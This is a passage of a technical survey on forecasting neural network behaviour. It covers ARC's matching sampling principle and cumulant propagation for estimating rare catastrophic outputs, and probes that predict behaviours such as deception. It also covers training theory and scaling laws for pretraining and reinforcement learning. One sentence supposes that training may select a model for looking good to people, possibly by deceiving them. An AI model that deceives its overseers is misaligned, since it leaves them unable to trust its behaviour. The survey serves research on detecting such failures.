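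The standard way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. A shortcut would calculate the average from the weights with less computation. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit multiplies one input by 3 and another by 4 and adds the results, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Sampling typically takes about 21,000 runs to get within 1 per cent of this figure.

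The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, is looking for shortcuts that would reveal very rare failures. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, a detector program labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose the detector raises the alarm only when three conditions hold together, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The alarm rate is then 10^-18, and finding it by sampling takes about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about this structure can measure the three rates separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply them. (At these numbers each event turns up only about once, so a precise estimate takes perhaps a hundred times as many runs by either method.)

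The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent. If a hidden connection between them raised the joint rate to one in a billion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the internals of the model and the detector.

### The matching sampling principle

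ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure can always replace sampling without requiring more computation. Let M_θ(c, x) be the number that a network with parameters θ produces, which may include the detector's verdict. The input consists of a context c and a remainder x, both random bit strings. The principle is then as follows.

For every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the parameters θ there is an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times the length of θ. For every tolerance ε, the estimator meets three requirements:

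- It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over contexts, satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- It is "mechanistic".

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples.

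ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator has to deduce the average from the network's structure, and cannot assume that inputs it has not examined behave like those it has. In 2026 ARC illustrated the difference from sampling with the question of what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone factorises 1,000 of these numbers, chosen at random, and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimator with no grounds for linking one number's result to another's counts the 1,000 known results and assumes that half of the remaining numbers have an even number of prime factors, which gives about 50.000002 per cent, much closer to the truth in this case.

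In other cases it would be absurd. If a network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs that the estimator tries, and π contains no explanation for this, the estimator has to keep its earlier assumptions about all the other inputs. ARC answers that if a network always outputs 1, there must be a short explanation, and π will contain it. The principle therefore depends on every regularity having an adequate explanation.

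ARC's argument for this is roughly as follows. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time according to a crude calculation, but actually does so 49 per cent of the time. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. If it is too large to be an accident, it has a cause. Perhaps parts of the circuit share an input. The circuit "(A and B) and (B and C)" outputs 1 for an eighth of its inputs, but multiplying the rates of its two halves gives a sixteenth, because the multiplication ignores the shared B. An explanation can include the fact that B is shared. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only has to list the ten bits, and the estimator has time to try every combination.

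If the estimator had time for only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it would do only slightly better than sampling. That is why the principle states only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC expects an estimator that matched sampling in every case to beat it easily on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure, but the principle does not imply this.

Without the context c, the principle would be trivially true, because π could contain the average and G could output it. With a context of 100 bits there are about 10^30 averages to estimate, far too many to list, so π has to contain something more general. The bound holds on average over contexts, not for every context, because c may itself encode a program, and no explanation written beforehand could handle the hardest such program.

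The explanation, π, need not make sense to people, because only the estimator has to be able to use it. ARC imagines a text in some formal language, possibly as large and as unreadable as the network itself. For a model with two terabytes of parameters, π might fill another two terabytes. Most interpretability research instead looks for partial explanations that a person can follow.

### Explanations built during training

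An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so ARC also states a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed, follows the training run as it happens and produces an explanation π, taking at most a constant times as long as the training. The error bound now averages over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining took as long as training, a developer would need twice the computation to get a model whose rate of catastrophic outputs could be estimated, which ARC considers worthwhile.

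Someone who observes the training run can also learn facts that the finished weights don't reveal. Suppose training consists of trying many random networks and keeping the one that happens to have the highest average output. Nothing in that network's structure explains its high average, but an observer knows the network was selected for it. Cryptographic results show, on widely accepted assumptions, that no efficient method can find some properties of a network from its weights alone. ARC sees observing the training as a way around this limit.

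In one special case of the principle, the "architecture" is a universal computer and the parameters are any program, stopped after a million steps. A single estimator would then have to estimate the average output of every such program, given a suitable explanation of it. Solving this case would solve the whole problem, because any network can be written as a program that is only slightly longer. The diagonal argument does not refute the claim, because the estimator always has time for roughly one full run of the program. ARC also considers a version, which it calls "arguably bold", that has no explanations and uses the program itself as the random context. The estimator would then have to search for structure on its own and get closer to the right answer the longer it ran.

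### Following a distribution through the layers

In 2025 ARC reported estimators that match sampling for several random mathematical objects, such as the volume cut out by randomly placed planes. The first strong result for deep networks came from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studied untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are plain networks where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The estimator uses the weights of one particular network to estimate that network's average output over inputs that follow bell curves, without running the network.

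The method, cumulant propagation, starts with a summary of the input distribution, made up of cumulants, and calculates the corresponding summary for each layer in turn. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and the covariances, which measure how strongly quantities vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

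Each layer involves two operations. The network first forms weighted sums, and the cumulants of weighted sums follow exactly from those of their ingredients. For the covariances, for example,

κ(z_i, z_j) = Σ W_ia W_jb κ(x_a, x_b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs a and b, and W_ia is the weight from input a to unit i. The network then applies the ReLU, which bends the distribution out of shape. The algorithm approximates the ReLU by a sum of simple polynomials, calculates the new cumulants from these, and drops everything above a chosen order K. At the last layer, it reads off the mean. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general pattern as alternating exact steps of a calculation with simplifications that keep it from growing out of control.

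A network with one input shows what each order of cumulant contributes. Let x follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let two hidden units output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. An output unit takes their difference and applies another ReLU. If we ignore the covariance of the hidden units, we get a variance of 0.68 for the difference, and treating the difference as a bell curve gives an average output of 0.33. But the hidden units are never active together, so their covariance is −0.16. Including it raises the variance to 1 and the estimate to 0.40, which is exact. If the output unit takes the sum instead, its input is the absolute value of x and its average output is 0.80, but the same calculation with means and covariances gives 0.82. The bell curve assigns some probability to negative sums, which never occur, and correcting this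 error requires the third and higher cumulants.

In a wide network, each sum has many terms, so its distribution is closer to a bell curve and the higher cumulants are small corrections. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about this for networks with fixed depth, polynomial units and width n (the number of units per layer). Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The best version of cumulant propagation reaches the same error in time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster, provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n². This result is an average over random weights and applies to large widths, so the method may do worse on particular networks.

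The algorithm is demanding mainly because it has to track so many cumulants. A width of 256 gives about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are duplicates and the best version of the algorithm stores them more compactly. Cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once must be approximated more carefully. The covariance of two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single unit does not, so a crude approximation of the variance leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. When Wu and colleagues removed the parts of the algorithm that handle these repeated units, the error stopped falling with width.

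ARC then tested ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer against a reference value from about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, the best versions of its method had around a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and with eight, the versions that track fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. Comparing by amount of arithmetic somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since it often did worse than sampling when compared by running time, which ARC attributes to unoptimised code.

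For rare outputs the advantage was larger. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a unit's total exceeded 3, so that the average became a probability. With the amount of arithmetic they allowed, sampling could run the network 5,695 times, and it does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation was accurate to within 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. An earlier paper by Wu and Hilton compared several ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs. According to Wu and colleagues, some of these used the network's internals, and one group, called activation extrapolation, resembles their own approach.

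Anyone who can calculate the probability of a rare failure from a network's weights can also train the network to reduce that probability. Ordinary training may never sample an input that triggers the failure, in which case no update penalises it. Wu and colleagues tested this idea by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using errors calculated from the weights instead of errors measured on sampled inputs. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and the network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

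### What depth, recurrence and training change

In 2026, ARC announced a contest to improve on its methods, which it acknowledged "break down as the depth grows". The first full phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units each, and entrants could use sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), which a contestant compiled with the help of a language model, surveys the published entries and reports that sampling did best among them. Methods that tracked only means and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Their errors in the mean carried over from layer to layer without shrinking or growing, so they accumulated over all 32. The gain from the organisers' own third-order method shrank from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, and the fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. The survey leaves out the entrants at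 the top of the leaderboard, who published nothing.

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), whose text was written by the AI model Claude Opus 5, describes a contest entry that estimates activations without sampling by adding learned corrections to cumulant propagation. At 32 layers, its squared error was about four times that of an improved sampling method using the same amount of arithmetic. When Pepper supplied the true means and second moments at every layer, the error fell to about a fifth of the sampling error. The single-layer formulas are therefore good enough, and the difficulty is keeping their inputs accurate through so many layers. Tracking the third-order cumulants exactly would have taken between 1.4 and 3.4 times the contest's entire computing budget.

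Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. The ratio L/n was 1/8 in the contest's first phase. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026 and uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Their ratio is 1/64, the same as for the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation beat sampling. If the conjecture is right, the method should lose much less accuracy in the second phase than it did in the first, but the number of cumulants rises steeply with width.

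Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, are harder to predict than MLPs, even when the weights are random. In a random MLP, each layer has its own independent weights, so the layers' computations are largely unrelated. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same weights to its own results, so ARC expects interesting structure to arise by chance far more often. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, so ARC thinks an estimator for random ones might come close to solving the general problem.

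Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their low-order cumulants are the important ones. Training may make a few high-order cumulants matter a great deal, since it selects weights for their combined effect. For example, a circuit that responds only to a certain combination of five features could leave almost no trace in the means and covariances. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. The base case is the network's random initial weights, and the missing inductive step is an algorithm that updates the explanation after each training step so that it always specifies which higher cumulants to track. One idea is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random.

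By 2025, ARC had got as far as a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights after that layer. ARC could record the relevant structure as an explanation but could not yet efficiently calculate the average from it. In 2026, ARC acknowledged that it did not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning learned structure into an explanation, and said that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

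Predicting a deployed model's behaviour also requires a description of its inputs, and no formula gives the distribution of what users type. ARC concedes that the share of people who ask for help with homework can only be measured. It proposes to learn about the inputs from samples and to reason mechanistically only about the model. ARC argues that training has selected the model's weights for looking good to people, possibly by deceiving them, whereas nothing has selected users' requests for this. This seems reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for attackers who search for inputs that cause failures.

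Wu and colleagues point out that, if the principle held for trained networks, researchers could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play. They would reason from the rules and from the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies. No work so far has come close to achieving this.

### Very small trained networks

*AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC released in January 2026, gives an idea of how far away this is. The networks ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that read a short list of numbers one at a time and must then output the position of the second-largest.

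The smallest of these has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input, so its task is to point to the smaller one. Because its units are ReLUs without added constants, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge the difference between the network's scores for the two answers is a linear function of the inputs. ARC's researchers calculated the error rate by examining each wedge. In most of them, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In two wedges, the network compares the numbers with coefficients that differ by about one part in 2^11, which tilts the boundary between its two answers away from the line where the numbers are equal. The network gets inputs between the boundary and that line wrong, and they make up about 1 in 2π × 2^11 of all inputs, or roughly 1 in 13,000. The calculation takes a handful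 of operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region is already wasteful at this size, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries between regions.

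ARC's researchers only partly understand a network with 432 parameters that picks out the second largest of ten numbers correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. They can say approximately what five of its 16 hidden units calculate. One tracks the largest number up to the second-to-last step. Others find the largest number when a particular entry is left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the maximum. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections that fit no such description, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. ARC has not been able to use this partial understanding to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and says it would regard such an estimate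 as a major breakthrough.

A trillion-parameter model is about two billion times larger than the small network. A few thousand runs of the small network, which take almost no time, give its accuracy to within about half a percentage point, so the result does not mean that the network is unpredictable. The failure matters for questions that sampling cannot answer, such as whether a model would do something once in 10^18 runs. A single good estimate would be weak evidence that a method works, because it might be right by luck. ARC proposes to test methods by adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy, and checking the estimates over many such variants.

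ARC also has a stricter test of whether an explanation is complete. The test adds up how surprising, in bits, the facts about the weights are that the explanation takes on trust. The explanation passes if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training exerted on the weights. For the network with 10 parameters, the researchers checked 14 signs and sizes, compared coefficients in four wedges, and relied on two near-equalities of about 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. It seems plausible that training exerted that much selection on this network. An analysis that listed the regions of a deep network one by one would fail, since the list would soon contain more bits than the weights.

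An alternative to an estimate is a proof. Checking every input provides one, but the proof is as long as the list of inputs. A compact proof would use the network's structure to guarantee a minimum accuracy in far fewer steps. If it treats a unit as computing a maximum when the unit only approximately does so, it must also bound the worst effect of the difference. It must add up the worst cases of errors that would partly cancel in an estimate, which may make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Partly for this reason, ARC no longer requires proof, and its estimators may assume that quantities are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise. As a result, an estimate can be badly wrong if the explanation omits something.

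### Tests of interpretability by prediction

Most interpretability research has a more modest goal than estimating averages from the weights. Researchers look for features of a network's internal activity that people can understand, and they have seldom tested these features by predicting what the network will do on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that they should. Researchers usually check an interpretation by altering part of the network and observing the effect. This can confirm that the part matters for familiar inputs, but it may not show what happens on unfamiliar ones.

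The paper's test uses transformers, the architecture of most language models, trained to judge sequences of brackets. A rule that only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gives the same answer on many sequences as a rule that requires proper nesting, but the first accepts ")(" and the second rejects it. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in a text. The researchers looked for heads whose activity on familiar sequences reflected the nesting of the brackets. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar kinds of sequences.

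This is the right sort of test for underdetermined behaviour, because a model's answers on familiar inputs cannot show which rule it follows. The success is less impressive the more models without such heads also apply the nesting rule. If nearly all of them do, one could predict the rule equally well without looking inside the model. The task is also very simple, and the researchers knew beforehand which rules to consider.

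*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) studies larger models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It reports that a linear probe can use a model's activations partway through the reasoning to predict how likely the model is to show a certain behaviour later. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probes did much better than random guesses and than always predicting the average rate. They also relied on different internal features from those that indicate that a behaviour has already happened.

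Those two comparisons set a low standard. A model has often written down what it is considering by the middle of its reasoning, so a reader or another language model might predict the outcome just as well from that text. A probe has to beat the best prediction from the visible text and the model's past behaviour to show that access to the parameters helps.

*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) tries to predict behaviour earlier, before the model has produced the first token of its answer. The researchers trained a second, smaller model to predict the language model's activations while answering from its activations while reading the prompt. They then took probes for behaviours such as deception, which they had fitted to real answers, and applied them to the predicted activations. The predicted activations retained information about how the model would behave. The predictions became more accurate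 as the number of different prompts in the training data grew, up to the largest number tested.

For comparison, the researchers also predicted behaviour directly from the activations on the prompt. This helps show whether the intermediate forecast is worth making, but because both methods look inside the network, it doesn't show how accurate a forecast from behaviour alone would be. Since the software draws tokens at random, any forecast made before the first token can at best give the probability of each kind of answer.

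Probes also do not meet ARC's standard for a mechanistic method. Researchers fit them to examples and assume that the same pattern of activity will accompany the same behaviour on new inputs. That assumption may hold well enough for common behaviours, which provide plenty of examples. It is least reliable for the rare failures that sampling misses, because there may be no examples to fit a probe to.

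## Predicting a training run from theory and from smaller runs

Predictions based on a network's trained parameters can only be made after training. Earlier predictions can be made by reasoning from the equations that describe training or by extrapolating from smaller runs. Both approaches now work for some quantities, nearly all of which are averages.

### Networks that theorists can solve

Take again the chain of two weights, u and v, whose product training pushes towards a target a. If the two weights start equal and the steps are infinitely small, the chain has an exact solution. Write p for the product uv, p₀ for its starting value and s for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Then

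p(s) = a / (1 + (a/p₀ − 1) e^(−2as)).

The product stays near zero for a while, climbs quickly, then levels off at a. With a = 2, a learning rate of 0.1 and both weights starting at 0.1, the formula predicts that the product reaches half of a at about step 13. Computing the updates one by one gives a point just after step 14, because real steps are not infinitely small.

Simon and colleagues report that Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that the training of a deep linear network (one without nonlinear functions between its layers) can split into many independent problems of this kind, one for each component of the relation between inputs and outputs. The network learns the strongest components first, provided it has the simple inputs and well-placed starting weights that such solutions need. If a second component has a = 1 and the same start, it reaches its halfway point at about step 23.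 Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and small starting weights strengthen this tendency in linear networks, but nobody can predict the timing comparably for a network of practical interest.

Another solvable case keeps the nonlinear units and makes the network extremely wide. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x, and let θ₀ be its starting parameters. As long as the parameters stay close to where they began,

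f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Wide networks can learn without moving their parameters far. Suppose the output sums contributions from n units, each divided by √n. If one weight in every unit shifts by 1/√n in the helpful direction, the output changes by n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 10,000 units, a shift of 0.01 per weight is enough. As the width grows, the required shift shrinks towards zero and the linear approximation of the network becomes exact.

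The course of training then depends on a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

which measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. With squared error and small steps, the kernel provides the shortcut already mentioned for models that are linear in their parameters. A theorist needs its value for every pair of training examples, and between each of them and a new input, and a million examples already make a trillion pairs.

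This solvable case is limited because the hidden units respond to any given input almost exactly as they did before training, so the network learns no new features. Simon and colleagues report that theories of this kind often overestimate how much data real networks need. Theorists later found that dividing the output by n instead of √n makes the weights move further, so the network learns features even at infinite width. They call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich.

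The scale of the output can determine which kind occurs in a network of ordinary size. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Someone who knew the architecture and data but not the output scale would not know which theory to apply.

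The rich case is closer to practical training but much harder to solve. Theorists have exact results for particular targets and simple inputs, but no general framework. They also have to assume that finite networks roughly approximate infinite ones, as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They say it would be false if finite size had some general benefit that developers could not get any other way.

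### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

The theory of wide networks has already given developers a practical tool. The best learning rate usually depends on a network's width, and trying several rates at full size is expensive. Yang and colleagues wrote the learning rate as

r = r₀ × width^c

and asked which exponents keep training interesting as the width goes to infinity. Every choice that neither stalls nor blows up gives either lazy or rich behaviour. The choice that gives the rich kind, with matching rules for the starting weights, is the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP.

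Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Yang and colleagues trained transformers of various widths on text from Wikipedia and found that under μP the best rate stayed nearly constant. A developer can therefore search for a good rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one.

The method works only if both models are wide enough. The supporting theory concerns infinite width, but the width of real networks is far smaller than the size of their datasets, so the theory does not fully explain why the method works as well as it does. Later work extends it to depth. The method is useful for predicting which setting will train the large model well, but it does not predict what the trained model will do.

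### The average path of full-batch training

The solvable cases mostly assume that the loss falls smoothly during training, but in real gradient descent it often does not. For the single weight discussed earlier, the loss had a curvature of 1, and training diverged at any learning rate above 2. For a curvature of S the limit is 2/S, so training at a learning rate r diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/r. A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and the limit applies to the largest, which researchers call the sharpness.

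Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained an image-recognising transformer with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing, the swings grew and the loss rose. Training should have diverged according to the theory of simple curved bowls, but the sharpness suddenly fell below 200, the swings shrank and the loss resumed its decline. This cycle repeated for the rest of the run.

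Older analyses left out a term that explains this. If the weights swing a distance x to either side of a midpoint, the average gradient over the swing differs from the gradient at the midpoint by about ½x²∇S. The swings therefore push the weights towards flatter regions, and larger swings push harder.

Following each swing is difficult. When the weights swing in k directions at once, a detailed account has to track roughly k² interacting quantities, and the motion is often chaotic. The average path is much easier to describe. If the weights swing in only one direction, it obeys

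dw/dt = −r [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)],

where w stands for the averaged weights and σ² for the average squared size of the swings. Nobody has to measure σ². Since the sharpness hovers at its limit, σ² must have the value at which the push towards flatter regions exactly cancels the tendency of the sharpness to rise. A more general version covers any number of directions.

Cohen and colleagues call this path the central flow. In their experiments it stayed close to the real weights over long stretches of training, while a path that ignored the swings drifted further and further from them. The central flow also correctly predicted the size of the swings. The swings apparently affect the long-term course of training only through their average size.

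The result holds for full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. Developers normally use a small random sample at each step, and there is no equivalent theory for that case yet. The derivation is informal, and the evidence for it is that its predictions match experiments. The predictions become less accurate as the learning rate grows, and are somewhat less accurate for RMSProp, a method that adjusts the step size for each parameter, than for plain gradient descent. It is also not known why the sharpness tends to rise.

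Calculating the central flow also requires the gradients of the loss and the sharpness all along the path, so using it in place of the run would still take a lot of computation. It is mainly useful for explaining training. For example, it shows that the loss along the average path falls steadily even while the measured loss jumps up and down.

### Whether these results add up to a mechanics

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of learning mechanics, their name for the theory of coarse averages they hope for. They want it to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. They prefer accurate statements about typical cases to guarantees about the worst case, so their programme differs from the impossibility theorems about specially designed programs and training examples.

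They answer several objections, including the complaint that decades of work have not produced a theory. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that researchers from physics and other fields have joined the effort. These replies give reasons to keep trying but are hardly evidence of success.

A more serious objection is that theorists understand only systems far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of whole language models will take a long time, but point to partial theories that already help people build these models. The transfer of learning rates supports this reply well, because developers can check the prediction and it can save them money.

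Other critics say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that equations about weights are too detailed to reveal it. Simon and colleagues respond with an analogy in which learning mechanics is the physics of neural networks, interpretability is the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is the psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from the psychology and hope that interpretability will connect the two. This division of labour is sensible, but by adopting it they concede that learning mechanics alone will not predict a model's goals.

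They also think it more likely that human scientists will develop the theory with AI's help than that AI systems will work it out first. They argue that people who have to oversee AI will need a theory they can read themselves.

Nguyen is more sceptical about what the field has achieved so far. He writes that the predictive reach of theory is "often narrowly circumscribed", and that the regularities researchers find usually apply only in closely related settings. Few laws in deep learning extend as far beyond their original cases as the law of gravity, which describes both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. Simon and colleagues would probably not dispute the present facts, since their own list of open problems is long. They differ from Nguyen mostly in how much weight they give to the successes.

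### Scaling laws

The most widely used forecasts do not come from first principles. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or the computing power that went into training it. Suppose that for one family of models the loss L depends on computing power C as

L = 1.7 + (C/C₀)^(−0.1),

where C₀ is the computing power of a small run. The loss is 2.70 at C₀, 2.33 at 100 C₀ and 2.10 at 10,000 C₀. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing power removes, and each hundredfold increase shrinks the remainder by the same factor. If the loss uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to a typical probability of about 7, 10 and 12 per cent for the correct next token.

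A developer does not know the constants beforehand, so they train several small models, fit the constants to those models' losses, and use the resulting curve to predict the large model's loss. The prediction depends on the form assumed for the curve. A pure power law, which has no floor, drawn through the first two points would predict a loss of 2.01 for the third point instead of 2.10. Under the true formula, reaching 2.01 takes eleven times as much computing power as reaching 2.10.

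Within a family of architectures, test loss follows such curves closely, for reasons that are still unclear. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a power law from the mixture of tasks in the training data, with performance limited by whichever is scarcer, data or parameters. But Simon and colleagues find no framework that can robustly predict the exponents of realistic models before they are measured, and they regard such prediction as a decisive test for any theory of scaling. For now, a scaling law is more an extrapolation from earlier training runs than a calculation from the mechanisms that produce the loss.

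Success in predicting loss encouraged developers to forecast performance on particular tasks, which users care about more. OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-4 is a well-known early example. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites it among many such attempts and describes their overall results as mixed.

### Extending the curves to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because a model cannot solve more than all of its problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped one:

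R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the forecasts. They also ran the same recipe three times and used the results to estimate an error margin of ±0.02 for the ceiling.

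The study is convincing about what it tested, and unusually large, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours. But its forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the data, whereas developers hope to extrapolate loss curves much further. The forecasts also apply only to stable training recipes, and some of the design choices the researchers tried made training unstable as it went on. In one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so a forecast for one recipe does not carry over to another that looks almost the same.

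The held-out test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs that used fewer problems per step, scores on the held-out problems kept rising while scores on other tests stopped improving early, which the fitted curve would not have predicted.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Both fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly. Forecasts for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the observed computing power, but forecasts for coding and planning varied more because training was noisier. According to the paper, performance usually levels off only late, beyond the budget of most training runs.

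Suppose, as an invented example, that R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. A straight line in the logarithm of computing power agrees exactly with the S-shaped curve at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. At 40,000 hours the line gives 0.53 and the curve 0.52, a difference that would be hard to detect. At 160,000 hours the line gives 0.67 and the curve 0.58. A forecaster who fitted the line to the first 20,000 hours could therefore pass a test at 40,000 hours and still predict a result well above the ceiling of 0.6 at 160,000.

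### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Even a perfect forecast of loss may not show when a model will become able to do a particular task. Suppose a task requires 50 correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the task 0.5 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 61 per cent. The success rate on single steps rises gradually, but to someone who counts only completed tasks, the skill seems to appear suddenly.

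Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones show. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of score can produce the apparent jump. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that well-chosen scores remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow. All-or-nothing scoring cannot by itself explain a decline, since a model that improves at every step of a task also completes more tasks.

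The arithmetic supports Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that a sudden change in a score need not reflect a sudden change inside the model. The jump still matters, because a person who needs all 50 steps done has no use for a model that is 90 per cent reliable per step and may find one at 99 per cent valuable. Tracking single steps also helps a forecaster less than one might expect, because small errors in the per-step forecast compound over the whole task. If the forecast is 98 per cent per step and the true rate is 97, the model will complete the whole task 22 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 36.

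Errors are also not always independent. Suppose that a model gets every step wrong in one attempt in ten and makes no errors in the rest. It still gets 90 per cent of steps right, but it now completes 90 per cent of the tasks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* includes such correlations in its theory and argues that each task has a reliability ceiling for models of any size. It also argues that errors which accumulate as a model writes lower this ceiling further, at a rate that depends on how the tokens are correlated. If the ceiling were 99 per cent per step on the 50-step task and errors were independent, no model could complete the task more than 61 per cent of the time, however large it was. In this theory, the ceilings depend on the mixture of tasks behind the training data, so a ceiling for one mixture may not hold for another.

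### How well forecasts of task performance work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. The results closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. These findings count against applying one standard formula to every task. The other 61 per cent of cases may still be predictable, because performance can depart from a straight line and still follow some other regular pattern.

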